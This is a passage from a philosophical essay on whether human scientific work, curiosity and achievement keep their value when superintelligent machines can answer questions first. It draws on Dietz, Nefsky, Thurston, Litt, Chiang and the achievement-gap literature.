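
The formula measures something important only if Dietz is right that a contribution has to make a difference. His simplest case is a man who helps his nephew with homework that the boy would have worked out alone, just as quickly and with no more effort. The man helped bring about a good outcome, but Dietz thinks that in at least one important sense he contributed nothing.

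The homework example is less simple than it looks, because the teacher already has the answers and sets the work so that the boy will learn. An uncle who supplies the answers may do him harm. But if the uncle just keeps him company for an hour, that may do the boy good, even if it contributes nothing to the answers and he finishes no sooner.

Dietz's other case is an entrepreneur whose yogurt becomes very popular, although without it people would have eaten some other yogurt and been just as well off. One night she wakes up and wonders what it was all for. Dietz thinks her doubts are sensible. He grants that building the business was an achievement and made her life better, but thinks her life would have been better still if the yogurt had improved anyone else's. He doesn't think this depends on her wanting to make a difference, because her doubts would be just as sensible if, until that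 night, she had cared only about success.

He is probably right about yogurt, but a discovery may be different. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent Darwin an essay that set out the theory of natural selection, a year before Darwin's own book appeared. If only the head start counts, Darwin's was short, yet he is one of Metz's standard examples of a meaningful life. A defender of Dietz could say that Darwin's real contribution was the mass of evidence that convinced people, which Wallace would have needed many more years to match. That may be so, but people who admire Darwin have not usually made this comparison, and few would think his life much less meaningful if it turned out that Wallace had written an equally good book but not published it. Dietz allows for this, because he says only that achievements which make a difference are *especially* important. The biologist could lose the most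 valuable part of her work and still have something of value left.

Another way to resist him is to separate helping from making a difference, as Nefsky (2016) does in *Featured Philosop-her*. She discusses cases such as climate change and elections, where many people together bring about a result that none of them alone seems to affect. A single vote in a large election almost certainly won't decide it, but many voters feel that theirs helps their candidate win. Nefsky thinks they are right, and that a person can make real progress towards an outcome without making a difference to it. Much of science before the machines was like this. If fifty laboratories were working on a disease, closing any one of them might have changed little, but each could say that it was helping.

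Her account does not cover the biologist and the overnight machine, however. Nefsky holds that being among the causes of an outcome is not enough, because a cause can be superfluous. Her test is roughly whether the outcome is still open and whether people's efforts could be part of what settles it. An election, for example, is open until people have voted. If the machine will certainly answer the biologist's question tonight, the outcome is not open, and her experiments are superfluous even by Nefsky's more generous standard. Some philosophers think that standard is too generous. James Fanciullo argues in *What is the point of helping?* that it gives the wrong results in certain cases, and that people may therefore have no reason to help in any.

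### Whether the questions run out

Dietz argues for the completion of science on the grounds that physicists believe they understand the fundamental laws very well, that biology may never again produce anything as important as the theory of evolution by natural selection, and that there is some evidence that discovery is slowing. He says a moderate pessimist would expect people to answer the fundamental questions or find them intractable, leaving only details, and that only the most ambitious pessimist would expect people to answer every question.

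Slower discovery is weak evidence for this, because discovery would also slow down if the remaining questions were plentiful but hard. And what counts as a detail depends on who is asking. Why one kind of nerve cell dies is a detail compared with natural selection, but to the families of patients it is probably the most important question in biology. In mathematics, answers have so far led to more questions, as when people used the method behind the unit distance result on another conjecture. Even the mathematicians who told Understanding AI that machines might surpass them at everything objected to the suggestion that mathematics would then be "solved", because they thought solving open problems was only one of its aims.

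An endless supply of questions does not by itself help a person make a difference to what gets discovered if machines can answer each one before she can. It helps only if limited computing keeps machines from getting to every question first, and even then it depends on how soon the interesting questions run out. If there are 20,000 interesting questions and machines answer 10,000 of them a year, they will finish in two years, before she could complete a five-year project on any of them.

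Dietz also suggests that if the universe contained enough aliens with wonderful lives, some of them might already have made the discoveries that people hope to make. It is hard to see why this should trouble a scientist who will never hear from them. The first person on Earth to prove a theorem would still change what people know, even if it were already known on another planet. Similarly, someone who explained a proof in 17 million lines of code that hardly anyone can follow would be making a contribution, at least until machines could explain it sooner and better.

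### Choosing the question

taz's *KI löst Matheprobleme* (2026) pointed out that so far a human being at least has to type in the prompt. A machine that needs three hours to find an answer will not find it until somebody thinks of asking, which could take decades for an obscure question. If the biologist is the first to think of comparing the dying cells with a particular kind of cell that survives, her question brings the answer forward by however long the next person would have taken to think of it. Her contribution could be as large as if she had done the experiments herself.

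On Dietz's definition, asking a question would also have to be an achievement, and therefore difficult. Typing a question is easy, but thinking of one that turns out to matter may not be. Mathematicians worked on Riemann's question for 167 years. Asking a good question may still not satisfy the person who asked it. Duminil-Copin had posed 16 of the questions that OpenAI's model answered, so he had contributed about as much to those answers as a questioner can, but this did not console him.

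People may also lose the choice of which questions to study. The Leiden Declaration warns that questions that suit AI may get priority as technology companies become more involved in mathematics, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* (2026). A handful of companies would then choose the questions, and later machines might. Some experts who spoke to Live Science speculated that AI would invent new fields and take up problems that people had never considered. The same calculation would then apply to questions, with H as the time when a person would think of a question and M as the time when a machine would. A machine might even predict which answers people would value most, though some people would want to decide that for themselves.

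### Keeping problems back

People could still make a difference to what gets discovered if they kept machines away from some problems. Strogatz has spoken of a "national park" for problems, and Bostrom has suggested leaving some small mysteries to people. Bernard Suits, a philosopher of games, had the more extreme idea that Alexander the Great could have given back the lands he had conquered and started again. Dietz says the scientific equivalent would be to destroy the records of some discoveries so that people could make them again.

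Destroying records would be more drastic than creating a park, because it would take away knowledge that people already have, while a park would only delay new knowledge. Sinisa Slijepcevic, a mathematician at the University of Zagreb who also runs a company, complains that his colleagues' open letters show "an instinct to turn the clock back". His *Letter to young mathematicians* (2026), written with Claude's help, calls the present upheaval creative destruction and a major opportunity. His complaint would be fair against anyone who wanted to burn the October manuscripts, but it has less force against a mathematician who asks only that nobody put her problem to a machine for a few years.

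Dietz thinks every version of the strategy is futile and tries to explain why. Imagine that Sisyphus asks Heracles to leave and never come back. Now the gods will have no temple unless Sisyphus pushes the boulder, so his work meets the definition of a contribution. But sending Heracles away still seems pointless. The explanation can't be that dismissing him was a harm that cancels out the good, because Sisyphus is confident he can get the boulder to the top, and nobody loses anything.

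Dietz's solution is to judge contributions over a whole life. Sisyphus dismisses Heracles and then pushes the boulder, and together these actions leave the world no better than if he had done neither, so his lifetime contribution is zero. But if the goddess Athena sends Heracles away for Sisyphus's sake, Sisyphus's own actions over his life do make a difference. Dietz still feels that nothing has improved, so he proposes that the value contributions add to the world depends on the difference everyone's actions make together. By that measure Athena's help adds nothing, because the gods get one temple either way.

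The biologist's case shows how strong this reasoning can be. Suppose a government forbids machines to work on her disease, so that without her the answer would take twelve years. She finds it in five and, by the formula, saves 28 lives. But a machine could have found the answer tonight, so the ban and her work together lead to 20 more deaths than using the machine would have.

The argument against a park is weaker in pure mathematics, where hardly anyone is waiting for the answer and so the total comes to about zero. Dietz says that his proposal about the value of the world does not change his account of what is good for each person, so Athena's favour still makes Sisyphus's own life go better. If it also leaves nobody worse off, it seems odd to say that the world has not improved. Mathematicians who fenced off their own problems would be more like Sisyphus dismissing Heracles himself, but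 a park that somebody else set up for them would be more like Athena's gift. Dietz admits that his proposal is ambitious and rough, and it does not rule out the park on this point.

A more practical difficulty with the formula is that the more a problem matters, the more a person contributes by solving it. Others also lose more by waiting for her to solve it. It would therefore be cruel to reserve a problem for people unless it mattered so little that solving it would be a small contribution. Leaving Bostrom's small mysteries alone would be harmless because so little depends on them. The same follows from the joke about the Fields Medal. If it hardly matters when a theorem is proved, mathematicians can keep it for themselves with almost no harm to others, but they can't also claim to do others much good by proving it.

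A better defence of the park is that its problems train people. The Fields medallists' letter of September described problems as a way for students to develop their skills, according to The Straits Times. It also warned that without willing mathematicians to develop them, ideas from AI "would never become fully alive", as Mint quoted it, and that the chain by which mathematicians pass on their knowledge would break. Deutschlandfunk's *KI bedroht die Mathematik und stürzt Forscher in Sinnkrisen* (2026) reports a similar point that Strogatz made to the weekly Die Zeit. He said that young researchers have traditionally developed by working on open problems, and that years of struggling with them together create meaning, joy and personal ties. Dietz's argument does not apply to this defence. A world with a park might have mathematicians that a world without one would lack, so everyone's actions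 together would have made a difference, even if the theorems were the same. His nephew's homework is worthwhile for the same reason, even though the teacher knows the answers.

But if homework is enough to train people, they don't need a park, because they can practise on solved problems without looking up the solutions. A mathematics teacher writing on an American Mathematical Society blog thinks that working on unsolved problems also forces students out of an "answer-getting" mentality. The teacher found that most students believe every problem has a known answer that teachers can find. Superintelligence would make that belief nearly true. Students could break the rules and get the answer to any problem in the park within a night, and it is not clear that they would still think of the problem as open.

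Somebody probably would break the rules. Maximilian Stegemeyer, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Freiburg, told taz that he already knew of two doctoral students who were supposed to solve a problem without AI but received an idea for the solution from someone who had typed the problem into ChatGPT. If one person solves a problem this way, it is no longer open for anyone. It also matters what the students are training for. People used to practise on open problems so that they could solve more of them. If machines do that better, the skill needs another use, such as understanding what the machines have found or teaching it. Strogatz would still advise young people to study mathematics even if AI became better at it in every respect, and he gave school teaching as an example of where they would be needed.

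Biologists would have less need for a park. Their students could learn to investigate by working on diseases that machines had already explained, much as students now dissect frogs whose anatomy is well known. Patients would not have to wait for the students' results.

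## Curiosity and the wish to understand

People use the word "curiosity" for several different wishes, and a machine with all the answers would satisfy some of them and put an end to others. A student dissecting a frog may be eager to see how the heart works even though zoologists have known for centuries. That sort of curiosity never depended on contributing new knowledge, so it might survive superintelligence.

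### Four wishes

Take the biologist's question again, why a faulty gene kills one kind of nerve cell and spares the cells beside it. If she is curious about this, she might want any of four things:

- *The answer.* She wants to learn the cause, and any reliable source will do.
- *Understanding.* She wants to grasp how the fault kills the cell and why its neighbours escape.
- *Finding out.* She wants to get there through her own experiments and reasoning.
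- *Being the first to know.* She wants to know something that nobody else knows, if only for the evening before she tells a colleague.

Successful research used to provide all four at once, but a machine's answer provides some without the others, as it does with the goals on Tao's list.

| What she wants | If she reads the machine's answer | If she leaves it unread |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | She has it overnight | She goes without, by choice |
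| Understanding | She still has work to do, but with help | She can still reach it, more slowly |
| Finding out | She has lost the chance, for this question | She still has the chance |
| Being the first to know | She has lost the chance | She loses it as soon as anyone else reads the answer |

Someone who wants only the answer gains, and loses nothing, when a machine finds it. That describes the families, and often scientists too, since nobody wants to measure every melting point herself. But people can be wrong about wanting only the answer. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), William Thurston describes beginners who have a computer print the first 10,000 prime numbers and then find that they didn't really want the list. Thurston, who won a Fields Medal for work in geometry, saw the same thing in the controversy over the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are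 enough for any map and which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved with a massive computation. Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the proof, and that people still wanted one they could understand.

If the biologist wants to find the answer herself, reading it ruins that, just as a friend ruins a mystery by naming the murderer. Even if she refuses to read it, she will still learn parts of it. If the families start taking a drug that blocks a particular protein, she will learn much of what she was trying to discover from the drug's label, and she would have to avoid every colleague who had read the rest. She could still use a machine without spoiling everything, by asking whether her current idea is a dead end but not what the right idea is. Collas points out that learning that one has asked the wrong question used to take more time and effort than any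 other lesson in a mathematical education, and now takes almost none.

People can still work out for themselves what others already know, and Thurston counts rediscovering old mathematics among the joys of the subject. But someone who deliberately avoids an answer for the pleasure of reaching it is doing something close to playing a game. Whether that is enough depends on what makes an achievement worth having.

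Being the first to know is the easiest of the four to lose, because the biologist can't protect it by choosing not to look. It can still return in another form. Anyone can now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but hardly anyone knows why, and the first person to understand why will know something that nobody else does.

### Reading in Litt's library

The best-known case for optimism is a thought experiment about wanting to understand. In *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, published in February 2026, the University of Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt imagines a library that contains a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides who can lead a visitor to the answer to any question and explain it. The title comes from a Jorge Luis Borges story about a library that contains every possible book. In a passage that Understanding AI quotes, Litt says mathematicians in such a library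 would be "unbelievably excited, and immediately get to work". They would ask how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, then the Hodge conjecture, then their own pet obsessions, and work on each until they understood it.

In a library that already held every proof, no visitor could add a new one, but Litt doesn't think this would matter much. His job already consists of trying to understand things, so it "wouldn't even change at all," he told Joseph Howlett in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (2026).

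Litt is right about a large part of a mathematician's work. Almost everything mathematicians know was first found by someone else, and few of them enjoy it less for that. But Litt imagines the library as a reader would. Hampshire imagines it as a writer would, and asks what it would be like if all the masterpieces were appearing as fast as publishers could take them. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, quotes that question, and its author replies that if this happened to literature he might stop writing and then stop getting out of bed, though he would presumably still have plenty to read. Both views could be right, since the library offers unlimited understanding but takes away most of the discovery.

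Whether the job would stay the same also depends on who pays for it. A young reader who wrote to the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026), agreed that understanding is the main point of science and that AI won't take that pleasure away. But the reader was worried, and didn't know whether to start a research career if the models would soon make people useless. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis explains why this worry is reasonable. He says that under the profession's unwritten rules, definitions earn no credit, expository work counts against a person, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He quotes G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds". Many mathematicians value understanding and say it is their job, but universities have mostly paid for theorems, so someone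 who wanted only to understand could keep studying if they didn't need a salary.

Collas answers Hampshire by splitting discovery into "priority" (being the first in the world to find a result) and "the journey" (one person's passage from confusion to understanding). Machines will make priority scarcer, but he thinks it was never the part worth grieving over, because every researcher already assumes that some other trained mathematician could have reached the same result. He calls theorems and proofs the residue of the work because anyone with the training can reproduce them, whereas each person has to make the journey for herself. Thurston had similarly said that the theorems one brilliant person might prove alone are "wasted if nobody else learns them".

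But Collas's journey from confusion to understanding covers two of the four wishes. A student guided through a proof makes that journey, and so does someone who works the proof out after three years of searching. The machine leaves the first journey open to anyone but spoils the second. Collas could reply that the two are hard to separate, because he also holds that understanding tells people where to look and that looking produces understanding. He thinks that people who only check what machines produce, or label it as interesting, would gradually lose the judgement they were using. That is plausible, but it makes the optimists' case harder. If people understand mainly because they search, and they stop searching because the library has everything, they will also understand less.

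### How Thurston emptied a field

Something like this once happened on a small scale because of a person, Thurston, rather than a machine. His first subject was foliations, which are ways of filling a space with thin layers, like the pages of a closed book. The field was busy when he started as a graduate student. He quickly proved a series of dramatic theorems, including one that settles which spaces can have a foliation, and within a couple of years people were leaving. Mathematicians advised one another not to go into foliations because Thurston was cleaning the subject out, and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it. Graduate students stopped studying it.

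He says there were still many interesting questions left, and that they were probably approachable. He offers two other explanations. First, his papers were hard for newcomers to follow, because they recorded his conclusions without the background a reader needed and included cryptic remarks, such as one about the "helical wobble" of a foliation. Second, he had assumed that other people wanted answers they could apply to further problems, but they also wanted to understand for themselves and to get credit for theorems of their own.

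He acted on this in his next subject, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces. He conjectured that every such space breaks up into pieces with a definite geometric structure, and proved it for a large class of them. This time he put most of his effort into explaining how he thought. Every couple of months he sent course notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Many of them ran seminars on the notes, sometimes spending three weeks on the details of a single passage. He was also slow to publish all the proofs he knew, which left room for others, and the field flourished. Grigori Perelman proved the full conjecture in 2003 by another method.

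The evidence is limited, because Thurston is explaining why other people left and he had reasons to regret their departure. But *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) supports him on one point. In the introduction to the 1976 paper that supposedly killed the field, he called for more work, especially with the geometric methods of his predecessors, because his own method made the foliations hard to picture. Work has since resumed on some of the problems that interested him. Gaël Meigniez recently returned to Thurston's ideas and showed that a well-known theorem about foliations of three-dimensional spaces has no equivalent in higher dimensions.

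Thurston's example gives the optimists some encouragement. With the same abilities, he drove people out of one field and drew them into another, and the difference lay largely in how much he explained. But he also held theorems back, whereas OpenAI published hundreds of results in a single day in October. Even if it had explained every one of them beautifully, it would have done only half of what Thurston did, because it held none of those results back.

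### Why nobody can be told to understand

A more general argument for the optimists comes from the theory of knowledge. People know most things because someone reliable told them, but understanding does not seem to be passed on this way. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a house that burns down because of faulty wiring. A parent tells a small child the cause, and the child, who rightly trusts the parent, now knows why the house burned down. But the child has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, and so doesn't understand why the house burned down.

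Another philosopher, Alison Hills, describes the missing part as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation of it, put it in her own words, and work out what would follow if the reasons were slightly different. Suppose the machine tells the biologist that the nerve cells die because they cannot clear away a certain protein. If she believes it, she knows the cause, but she understands it only when she can say, for example, what a fault elsewhere in the same gene would do, or why a cell with a faster clearing mechanism would survive. Believing a true sentence doesn't give her these abilities, just as believing what a book says about balance doesn't enable anyone to ride a bicycle. So the machine can give her the knowledge, but she has to do at least some of the work of understanding it herself.

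Philosophers disagree about what understanding is. An essay in Boston Review collects recent proposals about understanding in mathematics, including that it means reconstructing the plan behind a proof, having the abilities needed to reason successfully, or having some more complicated relation to a piece of mathematics. The argument is simplest if understanding is a set of abilities, but it also works if understanding is reconstruction, because the reader has to do the reconstructing.

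Some understanding passes from one person to another almost instantly. An adult who is told that faulty wiring burned the house down understands at once, because she already knows about electricity, sparks and dry timber. Kenneth Boyd has argued on these grounds that testimony can transmit "easy" understanding. But testimony cannot supply the background in a sentence. Thurston saw this at a summer workshop in 1980, where he could explain some parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour for the analysts, while the reverse was true of other parts. A few parts should have taken two minutes, but nobody in the audience had the background to follow them in less than an hour.

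A superintelligent teacher would presumably be much better at this than Thurston. It could patiently find out what each person lacked and supply it, and the hour might shrink to ten minutes. It is less certain that people would do their share of the work. In a field experiment published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems, but when they lost it for the exam they scored 17% worse than students who had never had it. A chatbot told to give hints and hold back answers raised practice scores by 127% and did little or no harm in the exam. These were teenagers doing schoolwork, who may not have been curious at all. Still, the experiment suggests that how much people learn from a machine depends on whether it guides them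 or gives them answers.

The argument would fail if machines could write abilities straight into the brain, as Bostrom imagines them doing with knowledge. The biologist would then wake up understanding her nerve cells without having done anything. That is hardly a tragedy if she only wanted to understand, but she would have nothing left to do to fulfil that wish. In every milder case, she would still have work to do however fast the machine was, although a faster machine would reduce her marginal contribution.

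### Activities that never finish

If people could finish understanding the world in a week, the wish to understand it would soon stop giving them a reason to get up in the morning. In *Midlife* (2017), the MIT philosopher Kieran Setiya distinguishes two kinds of activity. *Telic* activities, such as walking home, writing a report or getting married, aim at an end point, and the name comes from the Greek word for an end. *Atelic* activities, such as going for a walk or spending time with friends, have no end point, although a person can stop doing them. Setiya thinks people who build their lives on telic activities are in an awkward position, because each goal lies in the future until they reach it and in the past afterwards, and reaching it ends what gave their days a purpose.

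A machine can finish a telic activity, such as finding the cause of a disease, before a person does, but it can't finish an atelic one, such as thinking about how cells live and die, because that has no end point. Thurston shows how long such an activity can last by listing ways of thinking about the derivative, a concept that students meet in their first calculus course. He gives seven, including the slope of a curve, a rate of change, and what one sees through a microscope of ever higher power. He then jumps to entry 37, which uses the language of advanced geometry, and remarks that there is no reason for the list ever to stop.

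Having no end point isn't enough to make an activity worth doing. Watching television has no end point, and Dietz counts a life of watching it among the poorer ones his scientist could have led. Setiya's distinction explains why a machine can't use up the biologist's interest in cells, but that interest is worthwhile only if cells are worth understanding.

A harder problem is that much atelic pleasure in research seems to depend on a telic aim. Chu wanted to spend years thinking quietly about her favourite problem, but thinking about an open problem mostly means trying to solve it. If she no longer hoped to solve it, she might not know what to think about next. Someone out for a walk, by contrast, can enjoy it without hoping to arrive anywhere in particular. Some scientists could probably shift from solving problems to contemplating them without much loss, while others would probably find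 that they had mainly enjoyed the solving. Tsimerman's remark that many people like mathematics mainly for the problem solving suggests that the second group is large, though nobody has measured its size.

### When nobody can follow the answer

Litt's library has excellent guides, but the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined a future without them in *Catching crumbs from the table*, a one-page story in *Nature*. The narrator edits a scientific journal that has not received a report of original research for 25 years. Genetically altered "metahumans" now do all the science. They share it directly from brain to brain, which ordinary people can't do, and the translations into human language puzzle even the most brilliant readers. Some human scientists have given up. The rest practise hermeneutics, the interpretation of difficult texts. They decipher old metahuman papers, take apart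 metahuman devices to learn how they work, and observe a giant collider under the Gobi Desert from a distance, using a metahuman detector they don't fully understand.

Chiang's scientists are better off than Litt's in some ways. The guides in Litt's library would give away the answer to any mystery on request, whereas people in Chiang's world still find things out. A scientist called Humphries, for example, can be the first human to decipher a set of ten-year-old papers on genetics. But Chiang's scientists understand less, and only in scraps. The narrator argues that they add to human knowledge just as original researchers did, and that they might notice uses metahumans would overlook, such as a therapy that would let people gradually upgrade their own minds. Critics in the story compare them to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when European steel tools were available. The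 narrator replies that the comparison would hold only if people were competing with metahumans, and in an economy of abundance they aren't.

That is a good reply, and it also applies to the biologist, since a person who doesn't have to compete can use a slow method. The therapy is a weaker argument, because a superintelligence that served people's interests would almost certainly notice that they wanted to be more intelligent. The narrator also sounds a little defensive, and ends by reminding readers that humans invented the technology that made metahumans possible.

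*Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons, describes Chiang's world as "oddly familiar" because scientists already spend a lot of their time interpreting other people's science. Mathematics now closely resembles that world. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, for example, is hermeneutics in Chiang's sense.

In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, the Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh gives two examples from mathematics of how strange machines' results could be. One concerns groups, a basic structure in algebra that textbooks define with a few short rules. A program called OTTER proved that a single peculiar equation can replace all of those rules. The proof takes about thirty lines. Venkatesh prints the first three and invites readers to work out how to get from each to the next, which is almost impossible. Breaking each step into smaller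 ones that a person would accept makes the proof unmanageably long. John Robinson, whose ideas played an important part in the project that produced OTTER, had pointed out in 1965 that logicians traditionally kept each step small enough for a human mind to take in at once, and that this limit is largely unnecessary for a machine.

The other example is only mildly strange. The problem is to find all positive whole numbers *a* and *b* for which the greatest common divisor of *a*ⁿ + *b* and *b*ⁿ + *a* stops depending on *n* once *n* is large. The only solution is *a* = *b* = 1. Venkatesh approached it in the usual way for number theorists, one prime at a time, and after some algebra he saw that the primes to worry about were those that divide *ab* + 1. Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof started from *ab* + 1 itself. Venkatesh doesn't know why it tried that number, but he could see that it was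 in effect dealing with all those primes together, and a trained number theorist can move between the two arguments fairly easily. He suspects that people work with one prime at a time because it suits human memory and lets them reuse what they learned at school.

Some proofs are bound to be too long for anyone to read. If a computer could calculate, from the length of a statement, the greatest length its shortest proof could have, it could tell whether any statement had a proof by trying all the proofs up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can tell this for every statement. So no computer can calculate that limit, and some short statements must have only fantastically long proofs. Nobody knows how many of the questions people care about can be settled only by proofs that long. A long proof can also have a short idea behind it, and people are looking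 for such an idea in the Riemann proof.

The record of a machine's search may help people who want to understand. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Discussion* (2025), a conversation among users of proof-checking software, Tao described working with AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, which improves its answers by repeated attempts. He found the traces of its intermediate attempts rather valuable, and in some ways more interesting than its final results. In the same conversation, Eric Vergo argued that machines could eventually provide better records than people do, because people forget their failed attempts and wipe their blackboards, while a machine can store everything. Timothy Chow objected that recording every blind alley would make the argument harder to follow. Thurston's experience supports Chow's objection, since his readers needed a way of thinking, and he had to work hard to put it into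 a form that other people could use.

### How strong the wish is

Arguments of this kind show that some forms of curiosity could survive, but not how strongly they motivate people. Economists have tried to measure what scientists will give up to do science. In 2004 Scott Stern published *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, a study of biologists who were leaving postdoctoral posts and had often received several job offers. He compared the offers each person had received, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, which would make comparisons between people misleading. Employers who let scientists pursue and publish their own research offered salaries roughly a fifth to a quarter lower.

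This is impressive, because people are rarely so willing to pay for an ideal, but it doesn't show that they were paying for curiosity. A scientist who wants to publish may want to understand something, to be the first to know it, to be known as the first, or to keep open the possibility of a university post. Michael Roach and Henry Sauermann later asked doctoral students how much extra pay would persuade them to give up publishing, and the amounts varied a great deal between students.

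A 2010 study by Sauermann and Wesley Cohen measured something closer to curiosity. It used a United States government survey in which scientists and engineers working for companies rated, on a four-point scale, how much they cared about pay, job security, independence, intellectual challenge and other features of a job. Sauermann and Cohen compared these ratings with the number of patents each person had applied for over about five years. Those who cared more about intellectual challenge, independence or money applied for more patents, and those who cared more about job security or responsibility tended to apply for fewer. People who worked longer hours also applied for more, but hours did not explain most of the link between motives and patents, so the motives seemed to affect how people worked more than how long.

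The survey can't prove that a taste for challenge causes inventions, since successful inventors may come to enjoy a challenge. Its wording is a bigger problem for judging which motives would survive if machines did science better. "Intellectual challenge" could mean the difficulty of understanding something, which Litt's library offers without limit, or the difficulty of solving what nobody has solved, which the library doesn't offer. Industrial scientists surveyed in 2003 had no reason to distinguish the two.

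Experiments hint that working with AI can make people enjoy their next task less when they do it alone. Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments in which 3,562 participants did short professional tasks, such as drafting emails, writing social media posts and brainstorming ideas. Some had help from a generative AI model on the first task, and then everybody did a different task alone. The help improved the work on the first task, but the improvement did not carry over to the second. When people who had used AI went on to work alone, they felt more in control, but their intrinsic motivation (their interest in the task for its own sake) fell by 11% on average and their boredom rose by 20%. People who worked alone throughout changed little.

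Nobody in these experiments was choosing a life's work, and few people are passionate about tasks like writing a performance review. The drop also came when the AI's help stopped, so it may show that people found the solo task dull by comparison, and it might fade after a day. A curious scientist with a question of her own could react differently. Neckrasov, the student who let AI pick out the pages he needed but kept the ideas for himself, was more motivated to read those pages. But the student Apoorva Panidapu reports in *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* that friends who came to the subject out of interest and for fun now feel disheartened. They can still read any mathematics they like, so they would have lost very little if they had only enjoyed understanding it. A good part of the fun was probably in working things out and knowing that they had done it themselves.

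## Achievement and games

Panidapu's friends can read any proof a machine writes, but they didn't find it themselves, so they seem to have lost a chance at *achievement*. Achievement in Bradford's sense takes difficulty and competence. Unlike a contribution, it doesn't have to make the world better, so the biologist could still achieve something after a machine had answered her question.

### Difficulty and competence

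In Bradford's *Achievement* (2015), a task is difficult for a person if it demands a great deal of effort from her, so the same sonata can be difficult for a student and easy for a concert pianist. Competence means that she brings about the result by knowing well enough what she is doing. If the biologist mixed up two samples and so happened to discover why the nerve cells die, her discovery would hardly be an achievement.

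Bradford finds the value of an achievement largely in the exercise of human abilities, above all the will, so an achievement can be valuable even if its product is worthless. People exercise the will whenever they persist at something hard, whatever the result. Suppose a machine has already answered a biologist's question, but she chooses not to read the answer and finds it herself five years later. Her work was as hard as it would have been without the machine, and she understood what she was doing, so by Bradford's test it is an achievement.

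Many kinds of activity pass this test, though. Guinness World Records credits Johann Hurlinger with walking from Vienna to Paris on his hands in 1900, which was difficult and must have taken some competence. Bradford's account explains why this impresses people, but few of them would want to spend their lives that way. The biologist needs to know whether her five years would be more like her old research or more like Hurlinger's walk.

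### The achievement gap

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm think the product matters more than Bradford does. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) combine her account with other philosophers' work on praise, and judge an achievement by four things:

- the value of what the person produces
- how far the result is due to her and not to luck
- what it costs her in effort, time, attention and stress
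- whether she acts voluntarily

These can partly make up for one another. A man forced at gunpoint to run a marathon has still achieved something, and Mozart may have composed an opera with less effort than a lesser composer, but the opera is no less an achievement. The product of an achievement can also be neutral in value. Danaher and Nyholm think it was neither good nor bad for the world that Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional, won 18 world titles at the board game Go, but his victories showed excellence that deserves praise.

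If a machine takes over a person's whole job, she can no longer achieve anything in it. The cases where she keeps a job alongside the machines are harder. Danaher and Nyholm describe three such roles, and the biologist might have any of them.

| Her role | What happens in the laboratory | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising | She plans the experiments and machines carry them out | Some of the effort, and some of the credit if she can't tell how the machine got its result |
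| Maintaining | Machines do the research and she keeps them running | Any direct part in the discovery |
| Following orders | A machine plans the experiments and she carries them out | The planning and the creative work |

Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation reduces three of the four things achievement depends on. The scientist's output becomes less valuable, as a road crew's work is less valuable than the concert. Her work demands less of her, because employers buy machines largely to save human effort. And the connection between what she does and what the laboratory discovers weakens or disappears. Danaher and Nyholm call this loss an *achievement gap*.

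People who supervise machines have the strongest claim to achievement, but even their claim can be weak. AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, had learned strategies that surprised its builders, so they could hardly take credit for its individual moves. Similarly, a mathematician who types a question into a model and receives a proof three hours later can hardly take credit for the proof.

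Danaher and Nyholm say little about voluntariness, because automation doesn't threaten it much. But superintelligence would help here. Most people now work because they need the money, and if everyone shared in what the machines produced, nobody would have to do science for a salary. Danaher and Nyholm suggest that people freed from work might choose their own paths to achievement in sport, art or family projects, but they warn that machines could open the same gaps there.

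They also suggest keeping a human touch in the product, as when people add carvings to machine-made furniture. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a theorem, except perhaps the explanation.

### Spread, swaps and autonomy

In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter (2024) distinguishes two claims that Danaher and Nyholm could be making. He accepts that machines will remove some chances for achievement, but thinks nobody has shown that people will have fewer chances overall.

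Scripter's main example is medicine. If a program lets a doctor in a poor rural district diagnose cancer as accurately as a specialist in Boston, the specialist's skill counts for less, but many ordinary doctors will save patients they would have lost, which is the purpose of diagnosis. He calls this *achievement spread*. In an *achievement swap*, a machine takes over one task and people use the time for another that also lets them achieve something. An economist told him that statistical software had replaced a lot of difficult calculation, and that economists now spend the time building better models, which is just as difficult and more enjoyable. Saha, who did weeks of routine mathematics in a day, seems to have made a similar swap.

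Scripter also supplies the best objection to his own argument. He imagines a healer who can cure any illness with a touch, and a company that sells the same power to everybody. More patients recover than ever before, but healing them is no achievement, because it isn't difficult. He replies that real doctors would still have plenty of hard tasks, at least in the near and middle term. That is a fair reply about the machines of 2024, but superintelligence would by definition be better at the hard tasks too. If it were also plentiful, a doctor who used it would be much like the healer. So spread and swaps can make up for lost achievement only while people are still needed for something difficult.

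Scripter is more convincing when he argues that Danaher and Nyholm misdescribe some of the losses. Their example is an Amazon warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm. Scripter doubts that choosing one's own route was ever much of an achievement. The work is also still physically hard, so by Bradford's standard it may be as much of an achievement as before. But the worker has lost control over where she walks and how fast, and managers monitor her through her handheld scanner. Scripter calls this an *autonomy gap*. The distinction matters in practice because managers who thought the problem was a lack of achievement might introduce contests and prizes but keep the scanner.

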